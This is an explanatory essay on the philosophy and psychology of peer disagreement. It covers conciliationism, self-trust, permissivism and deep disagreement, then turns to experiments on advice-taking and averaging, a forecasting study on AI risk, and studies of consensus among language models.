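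Christensen's lottery case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that a strong prior reason for your view doesn't by itself justify blaming the other person's reasoning. Your friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. Each ticket carries three numbers, and it wins if they add up to the winning number. You add them and find no match, which gives you even more reason than the odds did to think the ticket lost. If your friend then adds the numbers and shouts "I won!", you still shouldn't conclude that your friend can't add.

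Suppose each of you gets one sum in 100 wrong, and a wrong sum matches the winning number one time in a million. Before your friend spoke, the chance that the ticket had won was about one in 100 million. Now there are two possibilities. Either the ticket won (one in a million) and you made a mistake (one in 100), or the ticket lost and your friend made a mistake (one in 100) that produced the winning number (one in a million). These are almost equally likely, so your credence that the ticket lost should fall from almost 1 to about 0.5.

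Harry's case is different because competent adults almost never get 2 + 2 wrong by accident. He is more likely to be joking, testing a reaction or seriously ill, and Lackey can rule these out better for herself than for him. Conciliationists can accept this explanation, since facts about who is joking or ill don't depend on the disputed sum. On this explanation, her personal information matters in the example, rather than how strongly she believed the sum.

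Worsnip (2014) offers another explanation in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*. He thinks it matters how resilient a credence is, meaning how well it holds up against new evidence. This fits the two cases, because a credence that a ticket has lost can be close to 1 and still drop sharply after a single announcement, while hardly anything could change a belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

Harry may also have personal information, such as that he isn't joking. But he has no good reason to deny that 2 + 2 = 4, so he can't use Lackey's argument against her. It is harder to find such a difference between the two unlucky doctors, whose evidence came from different sources. Both had strong reasons for their diagnoses, and each knew more about their own care and honesty than about the other's. If Lackey's argument applied to them, each could conclude that the other was malfunctioning, and both would be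 wrong. The argument should not apply to most diagnoses, because competent doctors often disagree without anyone malfunctioning.

### Trusting oneself

Some philosophers think you may give your own opinion more weight than a peer's just because you can't do without your own mind. You have to use your own faculties to judge anything, including other people, so you must trust those faculties before you have any independent evidence that they work. You don't depend on anyone else's faculties in this way. Ralph Wedgwood thinks this kind of bias towards oneself is rational, and Enoch refuses to treat his own mind as one instrument among others for a similar reason.

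Ordinarily, you have some reason to believe what other people believe, because their faculties resemble yours. But Richard Foley thinks this reason disappears when a person disagrees with you, since "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Christensen quotes this passage and disputes it.

The usual reply is that self-trust would also excuse a novice who ignored an expert. Foley allows you to defer to someone when you have special reasons to think they are better placed to judge. But if disagreeing with you is enough to make a peer seem unreliable, it should make an expert seem less reliable too. Someone could answer that self-trust has only a small weight, enough to favor your view over a peer's but not over an expert's. Elga's argument from counting disagreements also applies to small weights. If you were only 55% confident of being right each time you and a peer disagreed, then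 after 1,000 disagreements you would be more than 99.9% sure that you had been right more often.

Your own point of view doesn't always favour you, either. It also seems to you that the colleague is as good a doctor as you are and disagrees with you. Alvin Plantinga defended standing firm by arguing that if a claim still seems true to you after a disagreement, you can do no better than go on believing it. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer after you have measured them, and you would be unreasonable to believe your eyes over the ruler.

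Peter van Inwagen suggested that someone may have an insight they can't put into words, which gives them evidence their opponent lacks. Richard Feldman replied that the opponent may have such an insight too. Suppose you and I look out of a window, and I seem to see the dean on the lawn while you see nobody. Neither of us can share the experience itself with the other, but both of us should become much less confident.

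Pasnau (2014), in *Disagreement and the value of self-trust*, thinks the equal weight view may be right about what pure rationality requires, as he argues in *Veiled Disagreement*. But he holds that self-trust is also valuable in itself, so what people ought to believe, all things considered, may differ from what their evidence supports. Barker (2020), in *Principles of Disagreement, the Practical Case for Epistemic Self-Trust*, describes how self-trust conflicts with having to revise a belief whenever someone disputes it. Trusting yourself means being optimistic about the methods you use to form beliefs, and such revision would require you to stop relying on them.

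Both village doctors can appeal to self-trust, which might excuse both for keeping their diagnoses. But it can't support an accusation against either, because the value of self-trust is not evidence of how the colleague read the tests. Foley's version does lead each doctor to call the other unreliable, but each would do so no matter which of them had made the mistake.

### When the evidence allows more than one answer

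The discussion so far has mostly assumed that when two people disagree on the same evidence, at least one has made a mistake. Permissivists deny this. They reject uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim. If the same tests justify more than one credence in malaria, a colleague with a different credence may have made no mistake. Their disagreement then doesn't suggest that you have made one, so you needn't change your mind.

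Kelly gives a case in which this seems right. Your credence in some claim is 0.7, and mine is slightly lower on the same evidence. Each of us has thought all along that the other's credence would also be reasonable. When we learn each other's credences, it is hard to see why either of us should change. Those who accept Uniqueness have to say that the case is impossible, because one of us must already be slightly too confident or not confident enough. In Bayesian terms, Uniqueness allows only one rational prior, which even most Bayesians who think some consistent priors are irrational find too strict. Uniqueness doesn't always require an exact number, though, because the one rational response to some evidence might be a range of credences, as Christensen points out.

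Christensen imagines a case with more at stake. Two doctors in the same practice share a patient and have the same records. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data slightly better. One doctor cares more about simplicity and gives A a credence of 0.65, and the other cares more about fit and gives it 0.35. The treatment for A is excruciating, but each treatment is much more likely to save the patient if its theory is true, say 90% rather than 10%. By the first doctor's credences, the painful treatment has a 62% chance of working and the other has a 38% chance. By the second doctor's credences, these chances are reversed.

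Christensen thinks the first doctor can't say, "Your view is just as reasonable as mine, but I happen to hold mine, so the patient gets the painful treatment." The doctor should either think the colleague has weighed simplicity and fit wrongly, or move towards the colleague's credence. If they met at 0.5, the two treatments would be equally likely to work, and they should choose the less painful one.

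In a related argument against permissivism, White claimed in 2005 that if your evidence allowed you either to believe or to disbelieve a claim, you might as well take a pill that gave you one of the two beliefs at random. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends permissivism, answers that people reason by different standards, and that you will expect your own to lead you to the truth more reliably than other standards would. A belief from the pill wouldn't come from your standards, so you would have no reason to expect it to be true.

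Some conciliationists say they don't need Uniqueness. Even if several responses to the evidence are reasonable, a colleague's dissent may show that you failed to reach any of them. Nobody thinks that $43 and $45 are both reasonable answers to the restaurant bill, so permissivism gives no reason to stand firm there. Permissivism is also easier to accept for small differences than for large ones. The same test results may make credences of 0.7 and 0.65 both reasonable, but it is much harder to believe that they could justify one person in being 99% sure of malaria and another in being 99% sure of bird flu.

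Permissivism is the only one of these arguments that could show that both sides reasoned well from the same evidence. One of the village doctors would still be wrong about the disease, but neither could call the other irrational. A doctor who prefers their own standards because they expect them to be more accurate must still make a milder accusation, that the colleague's standards are less accurate. Hanson's question about where priors come from applies to standards too. If each doctor picked up their standards from whoever happened to train them, each needs a reason to think their own teacher was better.

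## Disputes in which the two sides share too little to rank each other

Two doctors who dispute one diagnosis can usually agree about other things, such as which textbooks to trust and which past patients each of them diagnosed correctly. They can use this agreement to judge each other without relying on the disputed diagnosis. People who disagree about politics or religion often disagree about dozens of connected questions at once, which leaves them much less to judge each other by. If conciliation applied to these disputes as it does to disputes over restaurant bills, people would have to suspend judgement on almost everything controversial. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness and argues that his rule avoids it.

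### Ann and Beth

In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions too. So even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be the one who is mistaken when they disagree. Under Elga's rule, she may keep her view. If she thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's dissent should make her more confident. Elga says that readers who don't regard moral claims as factual can substitute a disputed factual claim from politics.

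One objection is that Ann is assuming her own answers to the connected questions. She could instead treat them all as one large question on which she and Beth disagree, and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Elga replies that she would then have no definite opinion left of Beth's reliability on that question. You can ignore the tabloids and still have a view of a celebrity, but if you set aside your belief that the Earth exists, you can't say whether the celebrity's last film got bad reviews. Ann may still think Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but she has set aside her opinion of how often people with such talents also have good moral judgement. Elga therefore concludes that the rule doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement on the larger dispute.

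On Elga's account, if Ann and Beth disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might have to give Beth's view a lot of weight. Elga thinks people should defer to others much more than they do. But he also thinks the people you count as peers on a controversial question will mostly be people who agree with you about related questions.

The village doctors can have this problem even though they share the same values. Suppose they also disagree about whether the blood test works, which medical schools teach sound methods, and what illnesses last year's patients had. Each can then say that the other has been wrong about nearly everything relevant. They can't settle the matter by comparing past diagnoses, because they would disagree about which ones were correct.

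### No reason to trust the other, or a reason to trust oneself

Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, objects that on Elga's view a small disagreement with a like-minded friend would unsettle Ann, while a profound disagreement with Beth would leave her as confident as before. He thinks this is the wrong way round. He also argues that Ann could still judge Beth by her intelligence, thoughtfulness and knowledge of the arguments, which matter in any field. Even if Ann had no opinion of Beth's reliability, that would be no reason to think Beth the worse judge. Someone with no grounds for preferring a claim to its denial should withhold judgement, so Ann should withhold judgement about which of them is more reliable. Simpson argues that, on a conciliatory view, Ann needs a positive reason to rank herself higher. He does not welcome this result, since it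 threatens many of people's most important beliefs, but he thinks the notion of a peer can't remove the threat.

Simpson demands the same strict rule that Christensen rejects. Christensen prefers a milder rule, under which you give way only as far as you have independent reason to think the other person is as good a judge. In his example, a man in a foil hat tells you that most people are deluded, and that Elvis told him only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes almost everything you could use to show that you are saner than he is, so the strict rule would make you give way to him.

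The milder rule also lets Christensen do without Elga's claim that Ann has no opinion of Beth's reliability. Ann knows that Beth is human, intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments, which may be enough for a rough estimate. As a dispute widens, Ann has less evidence for such an estimate, so the pressure to conciliate falls gradually. Elga's account doesn't easily explain this gradual fall, because on his account Ann either has an opinion of Beth's reliability or doesn't.

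Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, applies the milder rule to a series of opponents. A friend who shares all your moral views except the one on abortion should trouble you most. Someone from the other end of the political spectrum should trouble you less, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who rejects all your moral views, less still. Zelda disagrees with you about everything, moral or not, and you have no reason to think she is as likely to be right as you are. Under the strict rule, Zelda's dissent would be just as serious as the friend's.

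Vavova supports this with a case about two other people. If you know only that they are human and have radically different worldviews, you have no basis for thinking them equally likely to be right about anything. Likewise, if you set aside everything you and Zelda disagree about, you have no basis for thinking that you and she are equally likely to be right.

But Vavova doesn't think this entitles you to rank yourself above Zelda. Where you have no independent basis for comparison, conciliation doesn't settle whether you should change your mind or may keep your view. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that if there is no fact about what you should think of your opponent, there should be none about what you should think of the disputed question. Vavova answers that conciliation covers only one kind of evidence. Similarly, if you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, your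 credence in heads should be 0.5. If you don't know the chance, that principle doesn't apply, but other evidence may still determine what you should believe.

If a doctor rates a colleague's opinion no higher than a coin toss, the colleague's dissent leaves the doctor's credence where it was. So Christensen and Vavova are right that ignorance about an opponent doesn't by itself require anyone to give way. But the doctor's credence also depends on their opinion of their own reliability, and ignorance about the colleague does nothing to justify that opinion. If the doctor had to set aside everything that supports it, and rated themselves no better than a coin toss too, their credence would be 0.5. It would then have been 0.5 before the colleague spoke, so the dissent wouldn't be what caused the loss of confidence.

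Ann usually knows more about Beth than this. If she expected someone of Beth's intelligence and education to be right 70% of the time, and herself 90%, her credence should fall to about 0.79.

### Finding a peer in practice

Most of the philosophical debate concerns people who know that they are peers. *A Good Peer is Hard to Find* (King 2012) argues that such people are rare when the question is at all complicated. On King's definition, two peers must have the same evidence and be equally disposed to respond to it well, and they must have good reason to believe that they meet both conditions. Even if only arguments count as evidence, as King grants for the sake of argument, two experienced philosophers who have read widely on the same problem will know overlapping but different sets of arguments. To be sure of having the same ones, they would have to read the same books and articles, attend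 the same conferences and check that they had spent equal time thinking. If intuitions and experiences also count as evidence, it is even harder for two people to have the same evidence.

We could relax the definition to allow small differences, but a small difference may be decisive. King imagines two detectives who share every piece of evidence except the clue that proves the defendant guilty. The detective who has the clue may reasonably ignore the other's dissent. The definition used for the village doctors avoids this difficulty. It requires only that peers be equally likely to be right, so differences can cancel out. But to apply it, you need to know how well the other person judges such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement gives the example of a neighbour who disagrees with you about whether property taxes will rise next year. You may have no idea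 how closely the neighbour follows local politics.

In many disputes, it is unclear who has the better evidence or who handles it better. King thinks a sceptic should start from that, and doesn't conclude that dissent is usually harmless. The sceptic could argue that if you know someone denies what you believe, and you have no reason to think you are more likely to be right, your belief is not rational. The encyclopedia entry supports this with a comparison to weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell which is heavier, you will make the same decisions as if their weights were equal.

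Vavova replies that King's principle amounts to the strict rule and would require you to give way to Zelda. This is a good objection to the principle as King states it, but it doesn't affect most ordinary disputes. You may fail to find an advantage over someone because you compared training, records and evidence and found little difference, or because you had nothing to compare. Only the first gives you reason to rate the two of you about equally.

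Vavova accepts that conciliation sometimes requires agnosticism, as when friends who share most of their moral views disagree about abortion. She thinks there are fewer such cases than people suppose, because many moral disputes are really about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters crime. In the remaining cases, the evidence is often so unclear, and bias so likely, that people should have been less confident anyway.

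### Evidence that only one side can have

King's point about intuitions bears on Peter van Inwagen's defence of standing firm. Van Inwagen disagreed with David Lewis about free will, although he thought Lewis a formidable philosopher who understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. In a passage quoted in Elgin's *Persistent disagreement*, van Inwagen guesses that he has an insight that Lewis lacks and that he can't communicate. If he is right, the two did not have the same evidence, and Lewis's dissent doesn't show that van Inwagen misjudged his own evidence.

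Feldman replied with a case in which one observer seems to see the dean on the lawn and the other doesn't. If both are right about such things 95% of the time, each should now think it as likely as not that the dean is there. To be justified in favoring their own view, an observer would need a reason to think they could see more clearly, for example because the other had left their glasses at home. Simpson makes the same point about a juror who knows of a crucial piece of evidence that the other jurors have never heard of. The juror may stand firm because of what the evidence shows, not because nobody else has it.

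The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that your own experience counts for more as evidence than someone else's. This would let both observers keep their opinions, including the one who is wrong about the dean.

Lewis believed in infinitely many possible worlds, each as real as our own. Elgin thinks it very unlikely that she has an insight he lacked, and she can't find a flaw in his arguments, but she still can't believe him or even suspend judgement. She argues that people don't choose their beliefs, so she can't have a duty to change this one. But people can influence, through education, how strongly dissent tends to affect them. Elgin's inability to believe Lewis may excuse her from blame, but it is no evidence that he was wrong.

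A doctor with long experience of fevers may also have a feel for malaria that they can't put into words. If the doctor's hunches keep turning out right, colleagues will have a reason to trust them even if they don't have the same hunches. Van Inwagen can't produce such a record, because nobody has found a way to check who is right about free will.

### When the standards are in dispute

In some disputes, people disagree about what counts as a good reason. In *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, Barker separates ordinary disagreements, in which peers hold conflicting beliefs, from deep ones, which arise because the peers follow conflicting rules for forming beliefs. Vavova gives the example of someone who trusts a fortune teller's reading of tea leaves and so believes that the world will end tomorrow. To judge this person without begging the question, you have to set aside both your belief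 that the world will continue and your opinion of tea leaves.

The philosopher Robert Fogelin introduced the term "deep disagreement" in 1985. He thought that arguments work only where people share a background of beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a deep disagreement, the two sides disagree about that background, so they can be unbiased, consistent and careful and still fail to settle the dispute. Fogelin's examples were abortion and affirmative action, and he concluded that rational argument can't resolve such disputes. Feldman replied that the two sides could resolve the matter rationally by both suspending judgement. But people who disagree about standards may also disagree about when to suspend judgement.

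The difficulty comes from how anyone defends a method. Suppose you want to show that your senses are reliable. You see a cup, reach out and feel it, and ask a friend, who confirms that it is there. You have used your senses at every step. The philosopher William Alston called this epistemic circularity. An ordinary circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, whereas this one has premises you could accept only by already trusting your senses. Someone could confirm a crystal ball's reliability in the same way, by asking it whether its earlier answers were true. Alston thought it was still reasonable to go on using well-established methods that we have no serious reason to doubt.

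Michael Lynch applied this to disputes. Suppose one person learns about the distant past from fossils and another from a holy book. When they disagree about the age of the Earth, each can cite evidence, but if they keep asking each other why that evidence should count, both end up relying on the method they are defending. Lynch therefore looked for practical reasons to prefer some methods. He argued that people choosing methods for a society, without knowing which would prove reliable, would want ones that anyone could repeat and check. That is a reason for a society to adopt such methods, but it doesn't show the reader of the holy book that they lead to the truth.

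Philosophers' standard example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the Earth moves. Galileo argued from what he saw through his telescope, and Bellarmine appealed to Scripture. Richard Rorty argued in 1979 that we can't call Bellarmine's reasons unscientific without using standards that became accepted only because Galileo's side won.

Paul Boghossian replied in 2006 that Galileo's and Bellarmine's basic standards were not so different. Bellarmine trusted his eyes when he read the Bible, and he didn't consult it to find out whether it was raining. He reasoned about everyday matters as Galileo did, but added a rule that Scripture settles questions about the heavens. If he had evidence for this rule, the two men could assess it by their shared standards. Without evidence, it was arbitrary to trust observation on Earth but not in the sky.

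The history partly supports Boghossian. Bellarmine wrote in 1615 that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth goes round the Sun, theologians would have to reconsider how they read the biblical passages that seem to deny it, though he doubted that anyone could. Galileo accepted that Scripture could not be wrong and argued that people had misread it. The evidence was also weaker than it later became, because the phases of Venus that Galileo observed ruled out the ancient system but fitted Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles a motionless Earth, as well as they fitted Copernicus's. So Bellarmine could have applied the standards he shared with Galileo and still doubted that the Earth moves. Boghossian's argument is less conclusive about whether those standards could have settled how much weight to give Scripture, since someone might treat its authority as basic, just as others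 treat their eyesight.

### Why consistency is not enough

Elgin describes two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about whether the Neanderthals died out without leaving descendants. They have the same evidence and equal ability. If both stand firm, each must think that the other has reasoned badly this time, although neither can find the other's mistake. Elgin points out that nobody could then tell which of them was rational without first finding out who was right. Knowing that a belief was rational would therefore not help anyone find out whether it was true.

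Jack and Jill at least agree about what good reasoning is. When two people have different standards, each may be right that the other breaks the accuser's standards, even if both follow their own. Vavova mentions an extreme case, the counter-inductivist, who expects the future to be unlike the past.

Suppose a drug has cured 100 villagers in a row. One doctor has a credence of 0.99 that it will cure the next villager, and a counter-inductivist colleague has a credence of 0.01. The drug works again. The first doctor points out that the colleague's method has failed every time. The colleague agrees but, applying the method to its own record, concludes that the method is now almost certain to succeed.

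Both doctors obey the laws of probability, both can defend their method by its own rules, and each thinks the other is irrational. The next villager will either recover or not, so credences of 0.99 and 0.01 can't both be close to the truth. But consistency only rules out conflict among one person's own beliefs, so one person can consistently believe a claim that another consistently denies, unless the claim is logically certain or impossible.

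The first doctor therefore can't accuse the colleague of self-contradiction, only of having bad standards, and that judgment has to rely on the doctor's own standards. Boghossian thinks we may rely on our own standards unless we have a good reason to doubt them, such as meeting people who reason very differently and whose results impress us. The colleague gives the first doctor no such reason, because both accept that the villagers recovered and that the colleague predicted otherwise. Ann and Beth have no agreed results like these. Each looks back at the questions they have argued about and finds that she was right and her friend was wrong.

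## Whether heeding dissent makes judgements more accurate

Experimenters can avoid Ann and Beth's problem by asking questions whose answers they already know. They can then check whether people who give more weight to someone else's opinion end up closer to the truth. Most of these experiments ask for numbers, such as dates and percentages, because a person can move part of the way towards someone else's number and the experimenter can measure how far.

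### How far people move

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give an adviser's estimate less weight than their own. People can tell good advice from poor advice, but they discount both. Advisers also seem to lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured the discount with a formula:

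weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then showed them each guess beside another student's earlier guess and asked for a final answer. Someone who had guessed 1905, saw 1830 and settled on 1890 would have moved 15 of the 75 years towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.2. The students earned a bonus for each final answer with a smaller-than-average error.

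The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable, and Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weights averaged 0.44. Even so, the students' average error fell from 56.2 to 44.8 years.

Part of the discounting was sensible. Students who knew more history gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and those who knew less gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, with 48 people, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the first guess. The more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to nearby advice (24 years away on average) and 0.17 to distant advice (94 years away). Demotion would produce this pattern, since someone who is fairly sure of a date has more reason to distrust an adviser who is a century off. The less knowledgeable half did not give distant advice less weight.

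*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* later confirmed the general finding by pooling 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. So they gave even the advisers who sounded good no more weight than their own guesses.

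An average shift of 37% towards the advice can come from a mix of responses, with some people ignoring the advice and others adopting it. In four experiments that Jack Soll and Richard Larrick published in 2009, people kept their own estimate or adopted the adviser's outright nearly half the time, and took the midpoint only about a fifth of the time. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. Some form of compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

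Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the adviser's. Others blame overconfidence. Soll and Albert Mannes tested both explanations in 2011 and found neither adequate. The bias seems to depend on having formed an opinion first, since Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel found that people who had no chance to do so combined other people's estimates with little bias. Those people were in a position close to the one you have to imagine yourself in under Independence.

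### Averaging and choosing

Suppose two people's estimates miss the truth by a and b, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. The average of the two estimates misses by (a + b)/2. Squaring the errors and comparing gives

(a² + b²)/2 − ((a + b)/2)² = (a − b)²/4

When two people's estimates are averaged, the squared error of the average equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the estimates. The squared gap can't be negative, so the average never has a larger squared error than the mean of theirs, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

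The Suez Canal opened in 1869. The guesses of 1905 and 1830 miss by +36 and −39 years, so their squared errors are 1,296 and 1,521, with a mean of 1,408.5. The average guess, 1867.5, misses by 1.5 years and has a squared error of 2.25. The difference, 1,406.25, is a quarter of the square of the 75-year gap between the guesses.

These two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, call bracketing. When we measure errors in plain years, averaging must also beat the typical judge if two people's guesses ever bracket the truth, and otherwise only matches the typical judge.

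The formula also works for credences, if we count the truth as 1 when the patient has malaria and 0 when the patient has bird flu. The village doctors have credences of 0.99 and 0.01 in malaria. Whichever disease it is, one squared error is 0.0001 and the other is 0.9801, so their mean is about 0.49. If both doctors moved to 0.5, each would have a squared error of 0.25, so the mean would fall, but the doctor who was right would become less accurate.

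So the formula doesn't show that averaging beats the better of two judges. On a single question, the better estimate beats the average if both miss on the same side by different amounts. If they miss on opposite sides, the better estimate beats the average only when the other misses by more than three times as much. Over many questions, if the judges' errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the better judge beats the average when the other's mean squared error is more than three times as large, which means errors about 1.7 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better judge beats the average once the other's errors are about 1.3 times as large.

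Choosing the better judge also requires knowing who that is. Picking one of the two at random does no better, on average, than the mean of their errors, and averaging their estimates does at least as well. Soll and Larrick concluded that people should usually average, and choose only when one person is much better and it is easy to see which.

When both people's typical squared errors are known, it is best to weight each estimate in inverse proportion to that error. Someone whose typical squared error is three times the adviser's should give the advice a weight of 0.75. In practice, people have to estimate these figures, and someone who greatly overrates their own accuracy can do worse by weighting this way than by giving both estimates equal weight.

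But people can get most of the benefit of another person's judgement even if they give it too little weight. Suppose two people are equally accurate and make independent errors. If each has an average squared error of 1, averaging their estimates reduces it to 0.5. Giving the other person a weight of only 0.27 reduces it to about 0.61, which is nearly four-fifths of the same improvement. Yaniv likewise calculated that if his students had raised the weight they gave to others' estimates by 0.17, their errors would have fallen by only another 3 to 6%.

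The other opinion has to contain new information, though. In Yaniv's third experiment, with 76 people, the computer generated the advice by moving each person's own guess up or down by a fixed number of years. The average error barely changed, falling from 65.6 years to 63.4.

### Pairs who have to agree

Strangers' guesses about dates are far from a dispute in which each side suspects the other of bias. Liberman, Minson and colleagues (2011) came closer in *Naïve realism and capturing the “wisdom of dyads”*. They asked 82 people at an American university for their opinions on ten political issues, such as whether the Pledge of Allegiance should include the words "under God". Each person also estimated what percentage of other participants had said yes, which is a question of fact. Participants then learned a partner's opinions and estimates and could revise their own. On average they moved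 28.6% of the way to the partner's estimate.

People rated their own estimates as more objective than their partner's, and the larger the difference, the less they revised toward their partner's estimate. Those who had to rate both people's objectivity before revising gave their partner more weight. The bias blind spot therefore seems to harm people's revisions, and a simple prompt can reduce the harm.

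In the second experiment, 130 Israeli business students made similar estimates about eight issues in the conflict with the Palestinians. They went through four rounds.

| Round | What the students did | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimated alone | 18.4 |
| 2 | Saw their partner's estimates and could revise | 16.8 |
| 3 | Discussed each question and had to agree on one estimate | 15.6 |
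| 4 | Gave final estimates separately | 15.9 |

If every pair had taken the midpoint of its first-round estimates, the average error would have been about 15.9. Discussion was not significantly more accurate than that. It seems to have worked mainly by forcing the students to give their partners' estimates as much weight as their own. Most of the gain lasted once they were free to go back to their own estimates, and about half of the final estimates were the same as the joint ones.

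In the second round, the students gave less weight to partners who disagreed with them on the underlying political issue. They still did so in the fourth round, after hearing each other's reasons. The issue and the estimate are separate questions, and a partner on the other side may well know better what people on that side think, so the students discounted the partners who could have helped them most. However, Liberman and colleagues did not assign people to agree or disagree, so something else about the pairs may account for part of this discounting.

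In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), pairs who had made a joint estimate were more confident than individuals and gave less weight to an outside opinion, which made them less accurate than they could have been. Thomas Schultze and colleagues objected that a joint estimate deserves twice the weight of one person's, because it combines two people's estimates. Minson and Jennifer Mueller, who ran the experiment, replied that two people who have discussed a question no longer provide two independent estimates.

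### Experts who examined their disagreement

Much longer discussions between better-informed people can leave a disagreement almost unchanged. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI, and it published the results in 2024. The worried participants were all specialists in the field, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

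This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. Over eight weeks, the participants read and discussed each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the larger risk. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected that answering one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap between the groups, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

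The two sides differed mostly about the longer term and about their starting assumptions. The sceptics stressed how rarely such disasters happen, and expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The worried participants thought it plainly dangerous to build systems more capable than people. Each side tended to think the other bore the burden of proof. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, including through large falls in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

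The experiment was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how experts usually respond to disagreement. But the participants shared information for eight weeks and still differed by a factor of more than 100, so different information probably wasn't the main cause. Different priors fit the result better, including different views about how much evidence is needed to expect an unprecedented event.

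### What forced agreement hides

Reaching agreement may remove dissent that could have helped a group correct its errors, as experiments with language models show. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a usable answer in every round, the models were unanimous 39.5% of the time at first and 95.2% of the time after one round of debate, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong 24 times, and at least one model dissented in 16 of those cases. After three rounds, it was wrong 22 times, always unanimously. Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running the code on some test cases, which could correct two wrong verdicts before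 the debate and none afterwards. Persuasion explains little of the convergence, since about 80% of it also occurred in a matched comparison where each model was asked to look again without seeing the others' answers.

Teams of copies of one model have the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten copies of small models, which adopted the team's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Copies that rechecked their own work alone were at least as accurate and processed less than half as much text. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found that copies usually favoured a peer's answer over their own, and that hiding whose answer was whose almost removed this preference in one model. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that copies have no private evidence, so their disagreements are random variation and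 give no information about the question. But disagreement can be higher-order evidence. Among all 600 pieces of code that Shu's models judged, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the first vote was four to three, and 85.5% otherwise.

People can also lose the information in a dissenting opinion. If five doctors each write down a diagnosis and two write bird flu, a hospital knows to order another test. It wouldn't know to do so if the doctors talked first and reported only that they agreed on malaria. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict, and put some trust in agreement among opinions that were never independent. As a result, they can be more confident in their less accurate judgements. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that advice matching a person's first opinion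 can make overconfidence worse.

This is consistent with the benefit that the Israeli students got from agreeing. Taking the midpoint of their first estimates would have given them nearly all of that benefit and preserved the gap between the estimates. The gap is useful because when two people differ by 20 points, at least one of them is off by 10 or more. Replacing both estimates with a joint one loses this information.

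### Finding out who made the mistake

Averaging reduces the damage from an error without showing who made it. The most direct way to find out is to record who turns out to be right. Elga's rule depends on a record of past disagreements, but a short record is weak evidence of who is more reliable. Suppose two doctors disagree about a series of patients, each of whom has one of two diseases, and the better doctor is right in 60% of these disputes. The better doctor has only about a 75% chance of being ahead after 11 disputes, but about a 98% chance after 101.

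Scoring credences gives an answer sooner, especially when people are very sure of themselves. A well-calibrated doctor is wrong about one time in 100 when 99% sure, and would get three or more of ten unrelated diagnoses wrong only about once in 9,000 times. One false diagnosis may be bad luck, as a commenter on *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out, but three in ten would almost certainly mean the doctor was overconfident.

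A track record helps only if the outcomes arrive in time and concern the right question. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored some predictions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters typically expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI specialists expected it in 2030. Systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups' predictions were too late, the superforecasters' by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the pace of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust them less about how dangerous AI will be.

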